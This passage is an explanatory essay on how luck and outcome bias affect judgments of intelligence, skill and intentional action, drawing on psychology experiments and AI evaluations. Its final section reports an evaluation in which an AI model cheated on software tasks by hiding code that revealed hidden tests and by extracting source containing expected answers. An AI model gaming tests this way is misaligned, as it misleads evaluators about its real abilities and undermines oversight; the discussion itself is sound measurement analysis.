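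A bad result doesn't make a decision any worse reasoned. Results are more relevant to ratings of competence, because a successful operation may be weak evidence that a surgeon has steady hands.

Outcome bias can affect measures of intelligence that average judges' ratings. Judges who know how each decision turned out may let luck affect their ratings, whereas a measure of expected performance excludes it. The simplest precaution is to collect the ratings before the judges learn the outcome.

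### Luck and acting intentionally

People can also refuse to give credit for lucky success. In the experiments reported in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023) asked whether someone who succeeds by luck knows how to do what they did, and whether they did it intentionally.

In one story, Alvin wants to congratulate whichever colleague has been promoted to supervisor. A friend he normally trusts tells him it was Ed, and Alvin thinks he remembers Ed's email address. In fact Susan was promoted, and the address is hers. Alvin's message reaches her because his two mistakes cancel out, like those of the agent in the corridor. In the version without luck, the friend tells him it was Susan, and he correctly remembers her address.

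The other experiments used different kinds of luck:

- Alvin wants to lose a company lottery because he hates the prize, which is a cruise. He picks one of a million numbers at random and loses. In the version without luck, he knows which number will win because the lottery is rigged, and picks another.
- Mary, a guide whose group is lost in the desert, leads it towards what looks like water. It is a mirage, but there happens to be a hidden pool in the same place. In the other version, she has seen real water.
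- Silvia, a spy, has to send a signal at exactly 4pm. She relies on a clock that stopped at 4pm the day before, and happens to look at it at the right moment. In the other version, the clock is working.

Each participant read one version of one story and gave their agreement with each statement on a scale from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree). The averages were:

| Story | People | Knows how: without luck | Knows how: with luck | Intentional: without luck | Intentional: with luck |
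|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and two similar stories | 478 | 40.0 | 3.8 | 43.1 | −9.8 |
| Lottery | 157 | 39.0 | −6.7 | 43.7 | 2.1 |
| Desert | 159 | 18.1 | −19.4 | 28.3 | −10.8 |
| Stopped clock | 157 | 44.4 | 40.3 | 44.2 | 13.9 |
| Stopped clock, clearer question | 158 | 46.5 | 31.3 | 46.4 | 11.5 |

In every story, luck made people much less willing to say that the person had succeeded intentionally. It also made them much less willing to say that the person knew how to succeed, except in the clock story. Pavese and colleagues think that people took the statement about Silvia to mean that she usually knows how to send a signal on time, which is true. When the researchers asked specifically about that Tuesday and that device, luck lowered the ratings by about 15 points, though most people still seemed to think she knew how. This pattern is sensible because Silvia has a method that normally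 works, and people gave her credit for it while giving her less for this particular success.

Alvin's lottery is odd because he wanted to lose and had a 99.9999% chance of doing so. A tester who judged his decision by expected performance would rate it very highly, but she would give the same rating to any other number he could have picked. People may have hesitated to call the loss intentional because his choice of number made practically no difference.

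Pavese and colleagues explain their results by arguing that doing something intentionally depends partly on knowing how to bring it about, and that luck removes this knowledge. In most of the experiments, people's ratings of knowledge statistically accounted for some of the effect of luck on their ratings of intention. In the email experiment, the path through both kinds of knowledge accounted for only about a fifth of that effect. People answered all the questions on one page in a fixed order, with knowledge first, which may have encouraged them to make their later answers match.

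*Luck and Intentional Action* proposes that people call an outcome intentional if the person's desire for it seems to have been a strong cause of it, and that luck makes this causal link look weak and unreliable. This explanation doesn't depend on knowledge. It fits the lottery well, since Alvin's desire to lose hardly affected whether he lost. It also explains how people can rate two agents with the same mental states differently when luck played a larger part in one agent's success.

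### Mistake or ordinary concept

Some of the credit people give for luck is clearly a mistake. Baron and Hershey asked some of their students about the quality of the thinking, which the outcome could not have changed.

It is harder to say that the outcome group in the maze study was wrong. "How intelligent is this mouse?" can be about the mouse's method or about how well it does, and this group consistently answered the second question. They may have been correctly using an outcome-based concept of intelligence, or they may have shared the strategy group's concept and inferred a hidden skill from the mouse's quick success.

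To test whether people rating the mouse had inferred a hidden skill, we could tell them that it had no information about the treat and ask them to rate it again. Their ratings should fall if they had inferred a skill, but not if their concept of intelligence includes luck. Many of Baron and Hershey's students gave credit for luck even though they had this sort of information, which suggests that inference isn't the whole explanation. But they were judging decisions, so we can't tell from their ratings what they would call intelligent.

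The results on intention count against the idea that people generally treat success as enough. Ordinary speakers readily distinguish doing something from having it turn out right by luck. They made this distinction even when the person had behaved reasonably, as Alvin and Silvia had, so they weren't blaming anyone for bad reasoning. They weren't rating intelligence either, and most people would probably agree that a stopped clock can fool a clever person.

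None of these experiments can settle how researchers should define intelligence. Similarity to the everyday concept was only one of Chen's four criteria for comparing definitions, and a definition can't closely match a concept that people split 19 to 11 over. The experiments are more useful as a warning against defending a definition by saying that everyone would agree about a particular case.

### Right actions with wrong explanations

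Language models can explain their choices, so a tester can grade the explanation separately from the result. Chacón Sartori (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a check. In each of ten rounds, the model read measurements, proposed what was limiting performance, chose one change from a list, and then saw the result.

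He used two tasks. In the first, the model tried to speed up ten small programs by changing how a compiler, the software that turns a program into machine instructions, handled their loops. It had 12 possible changes and only indirect measurements, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its cache, a small and very fast memory. In the second, it tried to improve the training of a small image-recognition network by changing settings such as the learning rate. It had 24 possible changes and direct measurements of how large the network's errors were and how stable the training was.

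An action succeeded if performance improved. An explanation succeeded if the measurements changed in the way it predicted.

| Task | Successful actions | Successful explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training a network | 60% | 90% |

If both percentages in a row cover the same rounds, the action succeeded but the explanation failed in at least 31% of rounds in the first task, and the explanation succeeded but the action failed in at least 30% of rounds in the second.

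In one case of the first kind, the model proposed vectorization, which makes the processor handle several numbers at once, on the grounds that it would reduce cache misses. The program got up to 1.3% faster, but its cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. Chacón Sartori thinks the improvement probably came from something the model had no access to, such as how the processor fetches data in advance.

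In one of the reverse cases, the model's diagnosis was that switching to a different training method had made the training unstable, and the measurements confirmed this. The model then limited the size of the network's adjustments, a common remedy for instability, but the network's error on new images rose from 0.77 to 1.17. Under a definition based only on outcomes, the model gets no credit, although its diagnosis was correct.

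These percentages are rough, because a measurement can change as predicted for an unrelated reason, or a correct explanation can involve an effect too small to measure. Chacón Sartori estimates that such errors could shift the figures for explanations by 10 to 15 points. In a further test that varied how many earlier rounds the model could see, actions succeeded only 20 to 33% of the time on average, so the 72% may depend heavily on the set-up. Interpreting any of these rates as skill would also require knowing how often a random change would have helped.

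Chacón Sartori attributes the difference between the tasks to how much the model could observe. When the measurements provide little information, it relies on rules of thumb from its training, which often work even though its explanation is wrong. When the measurements are informative, it can identify the problem but still has to find a fix. He acknowledges that the tasks also differ in difficulty, the number of possible changes and the amount of established advice, so two tasks can't show that observation is the cause.

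### What a wrong explanation shows

Chacón Sartori calls the successes with wrong explanations lucky and compares them to Gettier cases and to Sosa's shots that are accurate but not apt. He also argues that the model's actions are not properly based on its explanations, meaning that its actions don't come from a correct understanding. Neither conclusion follows from the percentages alone.

A model can choose an action for a good reason and still explain it wrongly. The model may have chosen vectorization because it had learned that vectorization usually speeds up loops of that kind, then added an explanation about the cache because the instructions required one. This is close to Chacón Sartori's account, in which the actions succeed because the rules of thumb are sound. If so, the success was no luckier than that of a cook who knows that salted water improves pasta but gives the wrong chemical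 explanation.

But the model may also have acted on its wrong explanation, as the agent with the itching hand does. In both cases the action succeeds and the explanation is wrong, so a tester would need a causal test like those described for the doors to tell them apart. She could change only the reported rate of cache misses and see whether the model still chose vectorization. If it did, the rate was probably not its reason.

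People's explanations have the same weakness. Chacón Sartori cites a 1977 study by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people gave plausible reasons for preferring one item to another, but those reasons did not match how they had chosen. Few people would conclude that a poor explanation always means the choice was poor.

A better explanation does not guarantee a better action. When Chacón Sartori let the models reason longer before answering, the share of rounds in which action and explanation did not match fell from 50% to 20%, but the programs ran no faster. The standard version of the model, which had the most mismatches, achieved the largest speed-up. A tester who graded only the explanations would therefore have ranked the versions differently from one who graded only the speed.

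### When the model cheats

A tester also has to decide whether to count a success when an AI system passes a test by a method the test was meant to exclude. The goal the system reaches is passing the test, and it may do so deliberately and very cleverly, so this is not a case of luck or bad reasoning.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests it would have to pass.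 On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

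The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both are based on the same recorded behaviour of the same model. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding the answer to a long task that was meant to measure whether it could do the work. Counting it as failure probably underrates the model, because it may have cheated on some tasks that it could have completed honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work.

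In the terms used for the doors, the tester has to change the goal from "the submitted program passes the tests" to "the submitted program passes the tests without using forbidden information", since a history can meet the first condition without meeting the second. This restriction is reasonable, since a chess player who moves the pieces while her opponent is out of the room hasn't won in the relevant sense. But the tester then has to check how the agent succeeded as well as whether it did, so even an outcome-based score depends on her ability to detect cheating. Any cheating that METR missed would have counted as honest success and raised the 11.3-hour figure.

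The wording of a task can also affect the score. METR believes a model's rate of cheating depends partly on its instructions, so the same model might get a different time horizon if the instructions discouraged cheating more clearly. To judge GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of other leading systems at software and research tasks.
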